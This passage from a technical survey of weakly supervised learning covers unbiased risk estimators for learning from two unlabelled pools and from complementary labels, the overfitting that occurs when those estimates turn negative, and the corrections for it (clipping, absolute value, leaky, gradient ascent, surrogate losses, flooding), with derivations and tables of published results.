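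The third line bounds the bias from the correction. If every classifier in the class has $\pi R_p^+\ge\alpha>0$ and $(1-\pi)R_n^-\ge\beta>0$, then

$$\Delta=\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\alpha^2/M^2}{a^2/n_1+c^2/n_2}\right)+\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\beta^2/M^2}{b^2/n_1+d^2/n_2}\right).$$

(The published theorem swaps the sample sizes under $b$ and $d$, but its proof leads to this form.) With shares of 0.6 and 0.4, pools of 30,000 and a largest loss of 1, $\Delta$ is about 0.00002 if every classifier has an average loss of at least 5 per cent on each class. If that minimum is 1 per cent, $\Delta$ is about 1.3, and the bias term for clipping or the absolute value is about 25. The bound is therefore useless for a set of classifiers that includes very good ones. The 2018 bound for the uncorrected estimator has 4 where this one has 8 and no bias term, so the theory again gives no reason to prefer the correction.

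### A linear model and a network on the same pools

In 2020, Lu and colleagues trained a linear model and a five-layer network to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. The table gives test accuracies in per cent for the uncorrected estimator with logistic loss, after 200 epochs and at the best epoch.

| Shares of positives | Factor | Linear, best | Linear, final | Network, best | Network, final |
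|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 1.67 | 89.9 | 89.8 | 96.1 | 78.0 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 2.5 | 89.4 | 89.3 | 94.5 | 64.7 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 5 | 87.7 | 87.2 | 91.1 | 53.3 |

The linear model's final accuracy drops by 0.5 points between the first two rows and by 2.6 points across all three. If its estimation error were proportional to the factor and caused the whole 2.6-point drop, the first drop would be about 0.65 points. The factor therefore describes the linear model's decline fairly well, although the bound allows a much larger drop.

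The network in the same row has the same factor, but its final accuracy is almost 38 points below that of its best epoch, when it was still more accurate than the linear model. Similar pools make it somewhat harder for the network to find the right pattern, but most of the loss in accuracy comes later, when the network overfits the pools.

A simpler baseline shows the effect of such fitting. A network trained with ordinary logistic loss to tell the first pool from the second, as if these were the two classes, finished at 80.6, 70.6 and 59.9 per cent. A rule that copies the pool of the most similar training image would score about 80, 70 and 60 per cent, because these are the proportions of each class that sit in the matching pool. The 2020 paper gives different proportions in its text and its results tables, and this close match supports those in the tables. The network trained with the unbiased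 estimator finished below the baseline in all three rows, as backward correction did worse than no correction in the experiments with 20 per cent of labels flipped.

A network of this size can train without this collapse. In their 2018 experiments, Lu and colleagues trained a network with the same layers on MNIST, also without any correction function. With shares of 0.8 and 0.2, its final error was 2.6 per cent, compared with 22 per cent in 2020. With shares of 0.7 and 0.3, it was 4.2 per cent, compared with 35 per cent. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the error with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 was 2.9 per cent, the same as for a network trained on all the correct labels.

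The 2018 runs used the sigmoid loss, plain stochastic gradient descent and batches of 128 images. The 2020 runs used the logistic loss, the Adam optimiser and batches of 3,000. The coefficients were almost the same, so they can't explain the difference. The two losses gave similar errors on MNIST in 2018, so the optimiser and its settings are the more likely explanation.

### Does a negative estimate cause the overfitting?

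Lu and colleagues also plotted the estimated risk on the training pools next to the test error, using shares of 0.6 and 0.4 and 30,000 images in each pool. They trained a linear model and a network on MNIST and two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, each with both the sigmoid and the logistic loss. For the networks, the test error began to rise at about the time the estimate turned negative. For the linear model on MNIST, the estimate stayed above zero and the test error stayed reasonably low. They conjectured that negative estimates might be a reason for the overfitting.

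The runs with sigmoid loss are evidence against this. The sigmoid losses for the two labels add up to 1, so with balanced classes the estimator simplifies to

$$\hat R(f)=2.5\,\big[\hat R_1^+(f)+\hat R_2^-(f)\big]-2 .$$

The bracket is an ordinary loss for telling the pools apart, and it can't be negative. Subtracting 2 from it changes the estimate but not the gradient. Training without the subtraction would therefore produce the same network while keeping the estimate from going below zero, so the negative sign can't be the cause of the harm.

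The formula also explains why the two events coincide. The estimate turns negative when the average of the two losses in the bracket falls below 0.4. A perfect classifier labels 40 per cent of the first pool negative and 40 per cent of the second pool positive, so a network can't get the average much below 0.4 by learning the true classes. If the average falls well below 0.4 on the training images, the network must have learned something about which pool each image came from. Fitting the pools lowers the estimate and makes the classifier worse.

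The baseline that treats the pools as classes never has a negative loss, but its network's accuracy on MNIST still fell by 15 to 21 points after its best epoch.

Negative values could still matter under the logistic loss, because its corrected version has no lower limit, as with flipped labels. For an image in the first pool with a score of 5, the gradient pushing the score upwards is only 0.007 under the ordinary logistic loss but about 1 under the corrected loss. Training can therefore keep lowering the corrected loss on images the network has already memorised, which may be why the unbiased estimator did worse than the baseline.

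### Weight decay and dropout

Standard regularisation did not prevent the collapse. Lu and colleagues tested weight decay and dropout on the five-layer network, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4 and logistic loss. Weight decay penalises large weights, and they varied its strength from 0.0005 to 5. Dropout switches off a random fraction of units at each training step, and they varied that fraction from 0 to 0.8.

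Slightly stronger regularisation worked better, but the network still overfitted. Lu and colleagues argue that a penalty strong enough to prevent overfitting could also keep the network from learning the real pattern. This fits the bound, in which the factor of 5 multiplies capacity. Cancelling that factor would require cutting the complexity of the class to a fifth, which could raise the approximation error. Weight decay is also less effective with the corrected logistic loss, whose persistent gradient pushes the weights to grow much more strongly than usual. The test covers only one dataset and one network, so it doesn't rule out that some setting of these methods could work.

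### Three correction functions

In positive-unlabelled learning, only the part of the estimate for negatives can fall below zero. With two unlabelled pools, both brackets can, so both need a correction. When a bracket has a negative value $z$, the three versions treat it as follows:

| Correction | Value | Effect on the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | 0 | The bracket stops contributing |
| Absolute value | $-z$ | The step raises the bracket, at full strength |
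| Leaky | $\lambda z$, with $\lambda\le0$ | The step raises the bracket, at strength $\lvert\lambda\rvert$ |

The leaky version includes clipping ($\lambda=0$) and the absolute value ($\lambda=-1$) as special cases. When one bracket is clipped, the other still has a gradient, so the network can continue to learn from it.

The corrections also rank classifiers differently. Here are the values for four rules under zero–one loss, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4 and balanced test classes:

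| Rule on the training pools | Unbiased | Clipped | Absolute | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect classifier | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | 0 |
| Call everything positive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Separate the pools | $-2$ | 0 | 2 | about 0.4 |
| Call a random 60% of pool 1 and 40% of pool 2 positive | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0.5 |

The true risk of separating the pools is calculated by assuming that the rule classifies each new image the same way as the nearest training image. Memorising is still among the best of the four options with clipping, as in positive-unlabelled learning, but it is the worst with the absolute value. Neither correction can detect the random rule.

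The experiments contradicted this table's implication that the absolute value should protect best against memorising the pools. These are final test accuracies in per cent, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4. Kuzushiji-MNIST is a set of handwritten Japanese characters.

| Data | Linear, unbiased | Network, unbiased | Network, absolute | Network, clipped | Network, leaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 87.2 | 53.3 | 78.5 | 88.1 | 90.3 |
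| Fashion-MNIST | 83.7 | 63.0 | 80.9 | 83.8 | 86.3 |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST | 77.7 | 60.1 | 77.8 | 80.5 | 82.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.3 | 57.3 | 71.5 | 76.8 | 78.3 |

All three corrections help a lot, but only the leaky version makes the network clearly better than the linear model on every dataset. With shares of 0.8 and 0.2, all three scored 95.2 per cent on MNIST, so the choice of correction matters mainly when the pools have similar class proportions.

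Lu and colleagues argue that clipping wastes the information in batches with a negative bracket. That could explain why the leaky version did better than clipping, but not why the absolute value, which responds to those batches most strongly, did worst. The leaky version also had an extra setting to tune, $\lambda$. They say they chose it from a range between $-0.01$ and 1, although their definition doesn't allow positive values, and they don't report the values chosen. The results therefore don't show how strongly a step should be reversed.

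At its best epoch on MNIST, the network reached 91.1 per cent accuracy with the unbiased estimator, 90.3 with the absolute value and 91.5 with each of the other two corrections. The corrections hardly improved the best classifier found in training, but they helped by keeping the network close to it for the remaining epochs.

Later work has not settled on the same ranking. *Learning from Uncertain Similarity and Unlabeled Data* (2025) recommends the absolute value over clipping for a related problem where the learner has pairs of examples that probably belong to the same class. *Multi-class Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets with Partial Risk Regularization* (Tang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) reports negative estimates and overfitting with several pools and many classes, and instead holds parts of the estimate at set levels.

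Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift*, combine the absolute value with early stopping. They choose the stopping point on two held-out unlabelled pools, so they need no labelled validation data. But the factor also amplifies validation noise. With 100 records in each held-out pool, as in their experiments, and shares of 0.6 and 0.4, the estimated zero–one risk of a perfect classifier has a standard deviation of about 0.17. Comparing two checkpoints of one network is less noisy, because the checkpoints share many mistakes, but small differences will still be hard to detect.

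### When the shares are wrong

Wrong class shares did almost no harm in the 2018 experiments. Lu and colleagues multiplied the true shares by numbers between 0.8 and 1.2, and the error on MNIST with shares of 0.7 and 0.3 stayed between 4.19 and 4.25 per cent. This is mostly because, with the sigmoid loss and nearly balanced test classes, the shares change the size of the gradient and the constant in the estimate but hardly affect the relative weight of the pools.

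With a correction function, the constant matters because it determines when a bracket counts as negative. Kumagai and colleagues randomly raised or lowered each assumed share by 0.195 from its true value of 0.7 or 0.3. On one CIFAR-10 task, accuracy fell from 84.0 to 76.1 per cent. When they raised all the shares by 0.195 together, it fell only to 82.3. Independent errors can bring the assumed shares as close as 0.505 and 0.495, a difference of 0.01 that gives a factor of 100, whereas errors in the same direction leave the difference at 0.4. Their method also uses the shares to adapt to a change in the data between training and testing, so the correction function may not account for the whole drop in accuracy.

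A classifier's own guesses can supply the two pools. In *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning*, Asano, Kozuno and Baba (2025) asked a language model to sort unlabelled texts into likely positives and likely negatives, and estimated the share of positives in each group from only 50 labelled examples. They trained a classifier on the two groups with the leaky correction and $\lambda=-0.001$, which is almost the same as clipping. The new classifier sorted the texts again for the next round. Accuracy rose over five rounds on most tasks, including a protein task where the first sorting was about 55 per cent accurate. It improved little on a fake-news task that started at about 60 per cent.

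The estimator's derivation assumes that the positives in both pools are random samples of the same population, and likewise the negatives. This use doesn't fully satisfy that assumption, because the negatives that a language model places among the likely positives tend to be the ones that look positive. The pools then differ in more than their class proportions, so even knowing those proportions exactly would not make the estimate unbiased.

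## Labels that name a class the example does not belong to

A photograph of a cat can be labelled "not a truck". The label is correct, but with ten classes it leaves nine possibilities open. Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from Complementary Labels*, showed that a learner can estimate the risk of any classifier from such labels alone. To collect these labels with little effort, they suggested picking a class at random and asking an annotator whether the picture belongs to it. With ten balanced classes, about one answer in ten is "yes" and gives an ordinary label, while the rest are "no" and give complementary labels.

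### The unbiased loss

Let there be $K$ classes, and suppose the complementary label $\bar y$ is equally likely to be any of the $K-1$ wrong ones. Write $\eta_k(x)$ for the probability that input $x$ belongs to class $k$. The label "not $k$" can arrive only if the true class is a different one, and then it arrives with probability $1/(K-1)$:

$$P(\bar y=k\mid x)=\frac{1-\eta_k(x)}{K-1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \eta_k(x)=1-(K-1)\,P(\bar y=k\mid x).$$

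The expected loss at $x$ is $\sum_k\eta_k(x)\,\ell(k,f(x))$. Substituting for $\eta_k$ gives

$$\sum_{j=1}^K\ell(j,f(x))-(K-1)\sum_{k=1}^K P(\bar y=k\mid x)\,\ell(k,f(x)).$$

The second sum is the average loss on the complementary label. The corrected loss is therefore

$$\tilde\ell(\bar y,f(x))=-(K-1)\,\ell(\bar y,f(x))+\sum_{j=1}^K\ell(j,f(x)).$$

If the true class is $y$, averaging over the $K-1$ possible labels gives the sum of all $K$ losses minus the losses on the wrong classes, which leaves $\ell(y,f(x))$.

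In the 2017 paper, this result held only for losses that meet a symmetry condition, such as those built from the sigmoid loss. *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2019) extended it to every loss, including cross-entropy, the usual choice for deep networks.

Cross-entropy charges $-\ln p$ when the network gives the true class a probability of $p$. Suppose that $K=10$ and that a network has learned from the label "not a truck" only that the picture is not a truck. It gives "truck" a probability of 0.001 and each of the other nine classes 0.111. Whatever the true class is, the true loss is $-\ln0.111=2.2$. The loss on "truck" would be 6.9, so the corrected loss is

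$$-9\times6.908+(6.908+9\times2.198)\approx-35.5 .$$

The estimator is still unbiased. For the same prediction, each of the other eight labels the annotator might have given has a corrected loss of 6.9, so the average over all nine is $(8\times6.908-35.48)/9=2.2$, which equals the true loss. But the network trains on only one of the nine. If it lowers the probability of "truck" to one in a million, the corrected loss on that label falls to about $-91$ while the true loss stays at 2.2.

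### The zero–one loss never goes negative

With zero–one loss, any prediction has a loss of 0 for the predicted class and 1 for each of the other nine, so the ten losses always add up to 9. The corrected loss becomes $(K-1)\,[1-\ell(\bar y,f(x))]$, which is 9 if the classifier predicts the class that the label rules out and 0 otherwise.

The negative values in the example therefore come from replacing the zero–one loss with cross-entropy, a smoother *surrogate* that a network can minimise. With flipped labels, by contrast, even the corrected zero–one loss is negative when the classifier agrees with the label.

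A non-negative estimate can still be misleading. A rule that picks any class except the forbidden one for each training image has an estimated zero–one risk of 0, although it may be wrong on eight images in nine. A perfect classifier also has an estimated risk of 0, so the estimate can't be used to choose between them.

The estimate is useful for a classifier that did not train on the data, and Ishida and colleagues recommend it for choosing settings when no true labels are available. It is noisier than an ordinary error rate. If the true error is 10 per cent, the standard deviation on 5,000 held-out images is about 1.3 percentage points with complementary labels and 0.4 with ordinary ones.

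### A bound that grows with the number of classes

Ishida and colleagues also proved a Rademacher bound in 2017. Their classifier has one score function per class, each from a class of functions $\mathcal F$. The loss is a binary loss on the true class's score plus the average binary loss on the other scores. With a binary loss between 0 and 1, such as the ramp loss, the total lies between 0 and 2. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

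$$R(\hat f)-R(f^*)\le4K(K-1)L\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)+(K-1)\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} .$$

The factor $K$ in the capacity term comes from having $K$ score functions, and the same proof would also give it for ordinary labels. The amplification factor for this setting is $K-1$, which comes from the weak labels and appears in both terms.

For linear functions with $\mathfrak R_n\le1/\sqrt n$, ramp loss, 10,000 labels and 95 per cent confidence, the bound is 0.23 with three classes and 2.29 with ten. A classifier whose scores are all zero has a risk of 1, so the bound for ten classes guarantees nothing. Lowering it to 0.23 would take about a million labels.

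In the experiments, accuracy also fell as the number of classes grew. Linear models on MNIST, with 500 images per class and a quarter of them held out for validation, were 95.2 per cent accurate with three classes and 57.2 per cent with ten. However, the bounds are a poor guide to choosing a loss. Another version of the loss that compares scores in pairs has a maximum of 9 and a bound of about 35 for ten classes, yet its accuracy was 58.9 per cent.

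Yes-or-no questions also produce a few ordinary labels, and training on both kinds can improve accuracy a lot. On a task with 25 letters, Ishida and colleagues had 22 ordinary and 528 complementary labels per class. Accuracy was 11.9 per cent with the ordinary labels alone, 6.5 per cent with the complementary labels alone and 31.0 per cent with both.

### Correcting one class at a time

Ishida and colleagues (2019) trained models on MNIST with the corrected cross-entropy. The estimated risk of a linear model fell below zero after about 100 epochs. Its test accuracy peaked at about the same time and then slowly declined. For a network with 500 hidden units, the estimated risk fell much faster, and accuracy dropped sharply once the estimate became negative.

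To correct this, they split the estimate into one part for each class:

$$r_k(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(k,f(x_i))-\frac{K-1}{n}\sum_{i:\,\bar y_i=k}\ell(k,f(x_i)).$$

The first term treats every image as a member of class $k$. The second term uses the images labelled "not $k$" to subtract the expected contribution of images from other classes. On average, $r_k$ equals the contribution of class $k$ to the true risk, and that contribution can't be negative.

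The non-negative correction then applies to each $r_k$. A stronger version, *gradient ascent*, takes the reversed step from positive-unlabelled learning whenever any $r_k$ is negative in a batch. On flexible models, gradient ascent had the highest final accuracy and the uncorrected estimator the lowest, while all three methods had similar accuracy on linear models.

### One fixed label or a new one each epoch

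Chou, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead*, asked why the unbiased estimator overfits at all. They trained the same models in three ways:

- with the true labels and ordinary cross-entropy
- with the corrected loss and one fixed complementary label per image
- with the corrected loss and a new random complementary label for each image in every epoch

The experiments trained a linear model and a small network on MNIST, and the deep networks ResNet-34 and DenseNet on CIFAR-10, each for 300 epochs. The estimated risk became strongly negative with fixed labels, especially for flexible models. It fluctuated a good deal but did not stay negative with new labels each epoch.

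The corrected loss was the same in both cases, so the loss alone can't be the cause. The problem comes from combining it with a single label that is reused in every epoch. A network that lowers the probability of "truck" for one picture to get a loss of $-35.5$ will incur a penalty of 6.9 in the next epoch if the new label is "not a dog", but it never incurs this penalty if the label stays the same.

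But new labels also carry much more information. With ten classes, it takes about 25 epochs on average for every wrong class of an image to appear as a label, and by then only the true class is left. The experiment therefore compares one complementary label per image with what amounts to full supervision. It shows that the fixed label is the source of the negative risk, but not how to fix the problem when each image has only one label.

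### Gradients that are right only on average

Chou and colleagues argue that an accurate gradient matters more than an accurate risk, because a network trains by following the gradient of its loss. The gradient of an unbiased estimator is also unbiased, so its average over all possible complementary labels equals the gradient for the true label, but the gradient from a single complementary label can be very different.

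For cross-entropy, the difference is easy to calculate. Let $p_m$ be the probability the network gives to class $m$. The derivatives of the two losses with respect to the score of class $m$ are

$$\text{true label: } p_m-\mathbf 1[m=y],\qquad\text{complementary label: } p_m-1+(K-1)\,\mathbf 1[m=\bar y],$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With ten classes, one complementary label pushes the score of the forbidden class down with a strength of at least 8. It pushes every other score up with a strength of up to 1, including the scores of the eight remaining wrong classes. The downward push hardly weakens as the forbidden class's probability approaches zero, which is why the loss in the example kept falling.

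The variance of this gradient, summed over the scores, is $(K-1)(K-2)$, or 72 for ten classes, whatever the network predicts. The squared length of the true gradient is at most 2 and shrinks towards zero as the network improves, so the noise grows relative to the true gradient during training. Averaging over a batch reduces the noise, but with fixed labels the same errors recur in every epoch, and a flexible network can fit them.

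Ishida and colleagues' earlier observation about negative risk is consistent with this account. A batch's risk estimate is strongly negative when the network has fitted the large downward pushes and no other labels balance them.

### Rewriting the error before smoothing it

Chou and colleagues' alternative changes the order of two steps. The standard method replaces the zero–one loss with cross-entropy and then rewrites the result for complementary labels, which creates the negative terms. They first rewrite the zero–one loss, which gives a charge for predicting the forbidden class and nothing else. Only then do they replace that charge with something smooth, such as

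$$-\ln(1-p_{\bar y})\qquad\text{or}\qquad e^{p_{\bar y}} .$$

The two *surrogate complementary losses* increase with the predicted probability of the class that the label rules out, and neither can be negative. They give biased estimates of the cross-entropy risk, but their gradients vary much less from label to label.

Suppose a network gives the true class a probability of 0.91 and each of the nine others 0.01. We can compare the directions of two gradients with respect to the scores by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine between the gradient for the true label and the unbiased gradient for a single complementary label is 0.01. With the surrogate loss $-\ln(1-p_{\bar y})$ in place of the unbiased one, it is 0.71. If the network instead gives all ten classes equal probability, both cosines are 0.11. The surrogate loss therefore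 has no advantage in direction at the start of training, and its advantage grows as the network learns. Chou and colleagues measured gradient directions during training and also found the surrogate gradients closer to the true ones.

They also measured squared gradient errors. For a DenseNet on CIFAR-10, the reported error is about 0.05 for the unbiased estimator and 0.0002 for the surrogate losses. These figures are reliable only as orders of magnitude. The paper's formula defines the error as the squared bias plus the variance, so the variance can't exceed the error, but the reported variance of the unbiased estimator is 0.10, twice its reported error.

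Squared error also favours short gradients. For the network with ten equal probabilities, the gradient of $-\ln(1-p_{\bar y})$ has a squared error of 0.89, while a gradient of zero would have an error of 0.90. The unbiased gradient has an error of 72. A gradient can have a small squared error just because it is short, so the cosines are better evidence.

The table gives test accuracies in per cent after training with fixed, uniformly random complementary labels. The small networks have one hidden layer.

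| Data and model | Unbiased | Non-negative | Gradient ascent | Forward correction | $-\ln(1-p_{\bar y})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, linear | 85.0 | 81.8 | 81.9 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| MNIST, small network | 80.1 | 86.7 | 90.9 | 89.7 | 94.7 |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST, small network | 54.3 | 56.8 | 65.7 | 64.5 | 76.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10.9 | 30.8 | 37.4 | 50.6 | 47.1 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 29.1 | 33.8 | 41.1 | 54.6 | 53.9 |

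On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, the unbiased estimator does barely better than guessing, which would score 10 per cent. Forward correction reaches 50.6.

The last two columns also show how noisy such comparisons are. With uniform complementary labels, forward correction gives the loss $-\ln[(1-p_{\bar y})/(K-1)]$, which is $-\ln(1-p_{\bar y})$ plus a constant, so the two losses have identical gradients. Their results agree exactly for the linear models, but differ for the small networks by 5 points on MNIST and 12 on Kuzushiji-MNIST. These gaps must come from the choice of learning rate, random variation or details of the code. The same factors may explain a lead of 5 or 10 points over gradient ascent, but not the 40-point lead over the unbiased estimator.

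A surrogate complementary loss can still reach its lowest value on a network that has memorised which class each image does not belong to and learned nothing else. Like clipping in the earlier settings, using this loss removes the extra reward for memorising but does not penalise memorisation.

### Complementary labels as negative examples

The formulas so far assume that every wrong class is equally likely to be the label. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (Wang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2026) calls this assumption too strong, because real annotations are often unbalanced. The usual alternative is to estimate a full matrix $T$ of label probabilities, which requires some images with known true classes.

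*Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited* (Wang, Ishida and colleagues, 2023) avoids both by treating each class as a separate binary problem. For class $k$, the images labelled "not $k$" are confirmed negatives and all the others are unlabelled. This is positive-unlabelled learning with positives and negatives swapped. The paper's method, SCARCE, assumes that the images labelled "not $k$" are a random sample of all images outside class $k$, but the labelling rate can differ between classes. An image can have several complementary labels or none. *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels* (2019) already allowed several labels per image, but SCARCE does not need the labels to be chosen uniformly.

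Let $\pi_k$ be the share of images in class $k$, and $\bar\pi_k$ the share with the label "not $k$". Subtracting the negatives from the whole population leaves the positives:

$$\pi_kR_{p}^+=(1-\bar\pi_k)R_u^+-(1-\pi_k-\bar\pi_k)R_n^+ .$$

Here $R_p^+$, $R_u^+$ and $R_n^+$ are the average losses from classifying an image as class $k$, over the true positives, the unlabelled images and the labelled negatives respectively. With ten balanced classes and one uniform label per image, the weights on $R_u^+$ and $R_n^+$ are 0.9 and $-0.8$. This is the same combination as $r_k$ in Ishida and colleagues' correction, so SCARCE extends their formula to uneven labels. SCARCE requires the class shares $\pi_k$, which it can estimate from the data under a further assumption if they are unknown.

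The Rademacher bound is the sum of $K$ binary bounds. In the ten-class example, the capacity terms for each class are $3.6L\,\mathfrak R_{n_u}$ for the unlabelled images and $6.8L\,\mathfrak R_{n_n}$ for the negatives. Only about 1,000 of the 10,000 images have any given label, so if complexity falls like $1/\sqrt n$, the negatives' term makes up about 85 per cent of their sum. More unlabelled images would therefore improve the bound very little.

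The unbiased version overfitted, often around when its estimate turned negative, and SCARCE corrects it by using the absolute value. The bound for the corrected version shrinks at the same rate as before. On MNIST with uniform labels, a convolutional network reached 97.0 per cent with SCARCE and 96.0 with gradient ascent. SCARCE's advantage was much larger with uneven labels. In one test with a fully connected network, it scored 88.1 per cent and gradient ascent scored 66.0. Gradient ascent did better on CIFAR-10 with uniform labels, as one might expect when its assumption holds exactly.

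### Labels from human annotators

Until 2023, researchers tested these methods only on artificial complementary labels. In *CLImage*, Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023) asked annotators on a crowdsourcing site to pick a wrong class for each picture from four chosen at random. On CIFAR-10, the annotators mistakenly picked the true class 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for random answers. They also favoured some classes, choosing "airplane" and "automobile" most often overall but tending to name animals for pictures of vehicles.

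The table compares test accuracies in per cent for artificial uniform labels and human labels. CIFAR-20 groups the images of CIFAR-100 into 20 broader classes. Each method ran once assuming uniform labels and once with the matrix $T$ measured from the data.

| Method | CIFAR-10, uniform | CIFAR-10, human | CIFAR-20, uniform | CIFAR-20, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, uniform $T$ | 64.2 | 34.8 | 21.5 | 8.0 |
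| Forward, measured $T$ | 61.3 | 38.1 | 21.5 | 20.3 |
| Gradient ascent, uniform $T$ | 50.2 | 34.7 | 16.7 | 10.5 |
| Gradient ascent, measured $T$ | 50.7 | 30.2 | 17.6 | 6.2 |

On human labels, the measured matrix helped forward correction but harmed gradient ascent, which has to invert it. *CLImage* attributes most of the drop from uniform to human labels to wrong labels. The corrected loss magnifies these errors. Under the uniform formula, a perfect classifier incurs a loss of 9 each time an annotator rules out the true class. On CIFAR-10, where the error rate is 3.9 per cent, its estimated zero–one risk is therefore $9\times0.039=0.35$ when it should be 0. With 20 classes and the measured error rate of 2.8 per cent, the estimate is 0.53. This inflated estimate also makes it hard to choose settings without true labels, which *CLImage* lists as another obstacle to practical use.

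Wrong labels harm the surrogate losses too. *CAVA* (2026) notes that every complementary loss pushes the network away from the class the label names, so a wrong label pushes it away from the right answer. With all three human labels per image, SCARCE reached 42.0 per cent on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, and the best competing method reached 41.1 per cent.

Some standard remedies for overfitting create errors of this kind. *Intra-Cluster Mixup* (2025) reports that Mixup, which was part of the best method for heavily flipped labels, fails with complementary labels because sharing labels adds noise. For example, blending a cat labelled "not a dog" with a dog labelled "not a truck" produces an image that is half dog but has the label "not a dog". The paper finds that blending images of the same class works better.

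### Choosing which wrong classes to offer

With 100 classes, even a correct complementary label carries almost no information, because it leaves 99 possibilities. *CLImage* abandoned collecting labels for CIFAR-100 after existing methods failed on artificial ones. Mai, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes*, got around this by deliberately making some complementary labels more likely than others.

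If all pictures of cats share the same four options, and each other class has its own random set of four, a label narrows the true class to the few whose sets contain it. With 100 classes, about five remain possible on average. The true classes are unknown in practice, so Mai and colleagues used a network that had learned features without labels to group similar images, and gave each group its own four options. A vision-language model then picked the option that did not fit. Five images per class with true labels were enough to estimate $T$.

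The accuracies below are in per cent. "Random options" means that the vision-language model saw a new random set of four for each image.

| Data and method | Uniform labels | Human labels | Random options | Fixed options per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, forward | 65.0 | 39.3 | 56.6 | 81.2 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient ascent | 57.4 | 33.7 | 42.3 | 45.7 |
| CIFAR-20, forward | 20.5 | 19.8 | 25.4 | 50.8 |
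| CIFAR-20, gradient ascent | 13.6 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-100, forward | 5.5 | – | – | 46.7 |
| CIFAR-100, gradient ascent | 1.0 | – | – | 1.1 |

Forward correction's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 5.5 to 46.7 per cent. Mai and colleagues also used the same vision-language model to predict the true class and trained a network on those labels, which gave 36.5 per cent. On CIFAR-10, where naming the right class is easier, this direct method was the better of the two, at 85.1 per cent.

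Much of the new information probably comes from the grouping. Each group has its own set of four options, so a label gives information about the image's group even if the annotator picks among the wrong options at random. Based on their tests, Mai and colleagues also attribute most of the gain to the restricted options and less to the model's own preferences.

They explain the gain with a lower bound on the error rate. The bound falls when labels leave fewer classes possible. Like the Rademacher bounds, it can be uninformative. If the images almost determine their classes, as most photographs do, it is negative for both uniform and restricted labels, so it doesn't rule out any error rate.

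Gradient ascent hardly improved with the better labels and stayed at chance accuracy on CIFAR-100. It relies on the inverse of $T$, which can have very large and inaccurate entries when $T$ has only a few large entries per class, estimated from five images each. Forward correction uses $T$ itself, so it can use informative labels without amplifying the errors in the estimate.

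## Training to match known class proportions

The corrections for positive-unlabelled data, paired pools and complementary labels all take effect when part of a risk estimate falls below zero. Another group of methods trains the loss towards a target above zero, the value it would have for a perfect classifier. These methods give up some or all of the unbiased estimate so that the training objective cannot decrease without bound.

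### Flooding

The idea comes from ordinary supervised learning. A deep network can classify every training example correctly and still lower its loss by becoming more confident, and its test performance can get worse as it does so. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, proposed *flooding*, which replaces the training loss $\hat R(f)$ with

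$$|\hat R(f)-b|+b .$$

While the training loss is above the flood level $b$, training proceeds as usual. When the loss falls below $b$, the gradient changes sign and the step raises the loss, so the loss hovers around $b$. The non-negative correction has a similar reversed step, but its threshold is zero because risk can't be negative, whereas the flood level has to be chosen. To counter flipped labels, Toner and Storkey used flooding with a level calculated from the flip rate.

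For a fixed classifier whose true risk is at least $b$, the flooded estimate of that risk has a mean squared error no higher than the original estimate's. Suppose $b=0.10$, the true risk is 0.15 and the sample gives an estimate of 0.04. Flooding reflects 0.04 about $b$ to 0.16, which cuts the error from 0.11 to 0.01. Like the result for the non-negative correction, this one does not cover a classifier selected by training.

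Flooding doesn't prevent memorisation either, because a network that gives every observed label a probability of 0.905 has an average cross-entropy of 0.10, whether or not the labels are right.

What flooding may do is move the network to a flatter part of the loss surface. Holland and Nakatani (2024), in *Soft ascent-descent as a stable and flexible alternative to flooding*, point out that near the threshold it can alternate between lowering the loss and lowering the squared length of its gradient. A downward step of size $\eta$ from weights $w$ followed by an upward step of the same size leads to approximately

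$$w-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla\,\|\nabla\hat R(w)\|^2 ,$$

which is a small step towards weights where the loss changes slowly. Networks in flat regions often generalise well, though flatness isn't strictly necessary.

Holland and Nakatani also note that nobody has a rule for setting $b$, so people usually choose it on validation data. They object that flooding controls only the average loss, and their own method pushes each example's loss towards the threshold separately. That works with ordinary labels but doesn't carry over to unlabelled pools, where only the average loss has a known target. If every record in a 60 per cent positive pool is labelled negative, a perfect classifier has a loss of 1 on six records in ten and 0 on the rest, which averages 0.6. Pushing the loss on *each* record towards 0.6 would reward a network that gives every record the same intermediate score.

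### A target for each pool and class

Tang and colleagues worked with several unlabelled pools and many classes. Let $\theta_{mk}$ be the known share of class $k$ in pool $m$, and let $\Theta$ be the matrix of these shares. Let the partial risk $\hat R_{mk}$ be the average loss over pool $m$ when every record in it is labelled $k$. If there are at least as many pools as classes and the columns of $\Theta$ are linearly independent, the learner can estimate the risk without bias as a weighted sum of the partial risks. The weights $w_{mk}$ come from inverting $\Theta$, and some are negative.

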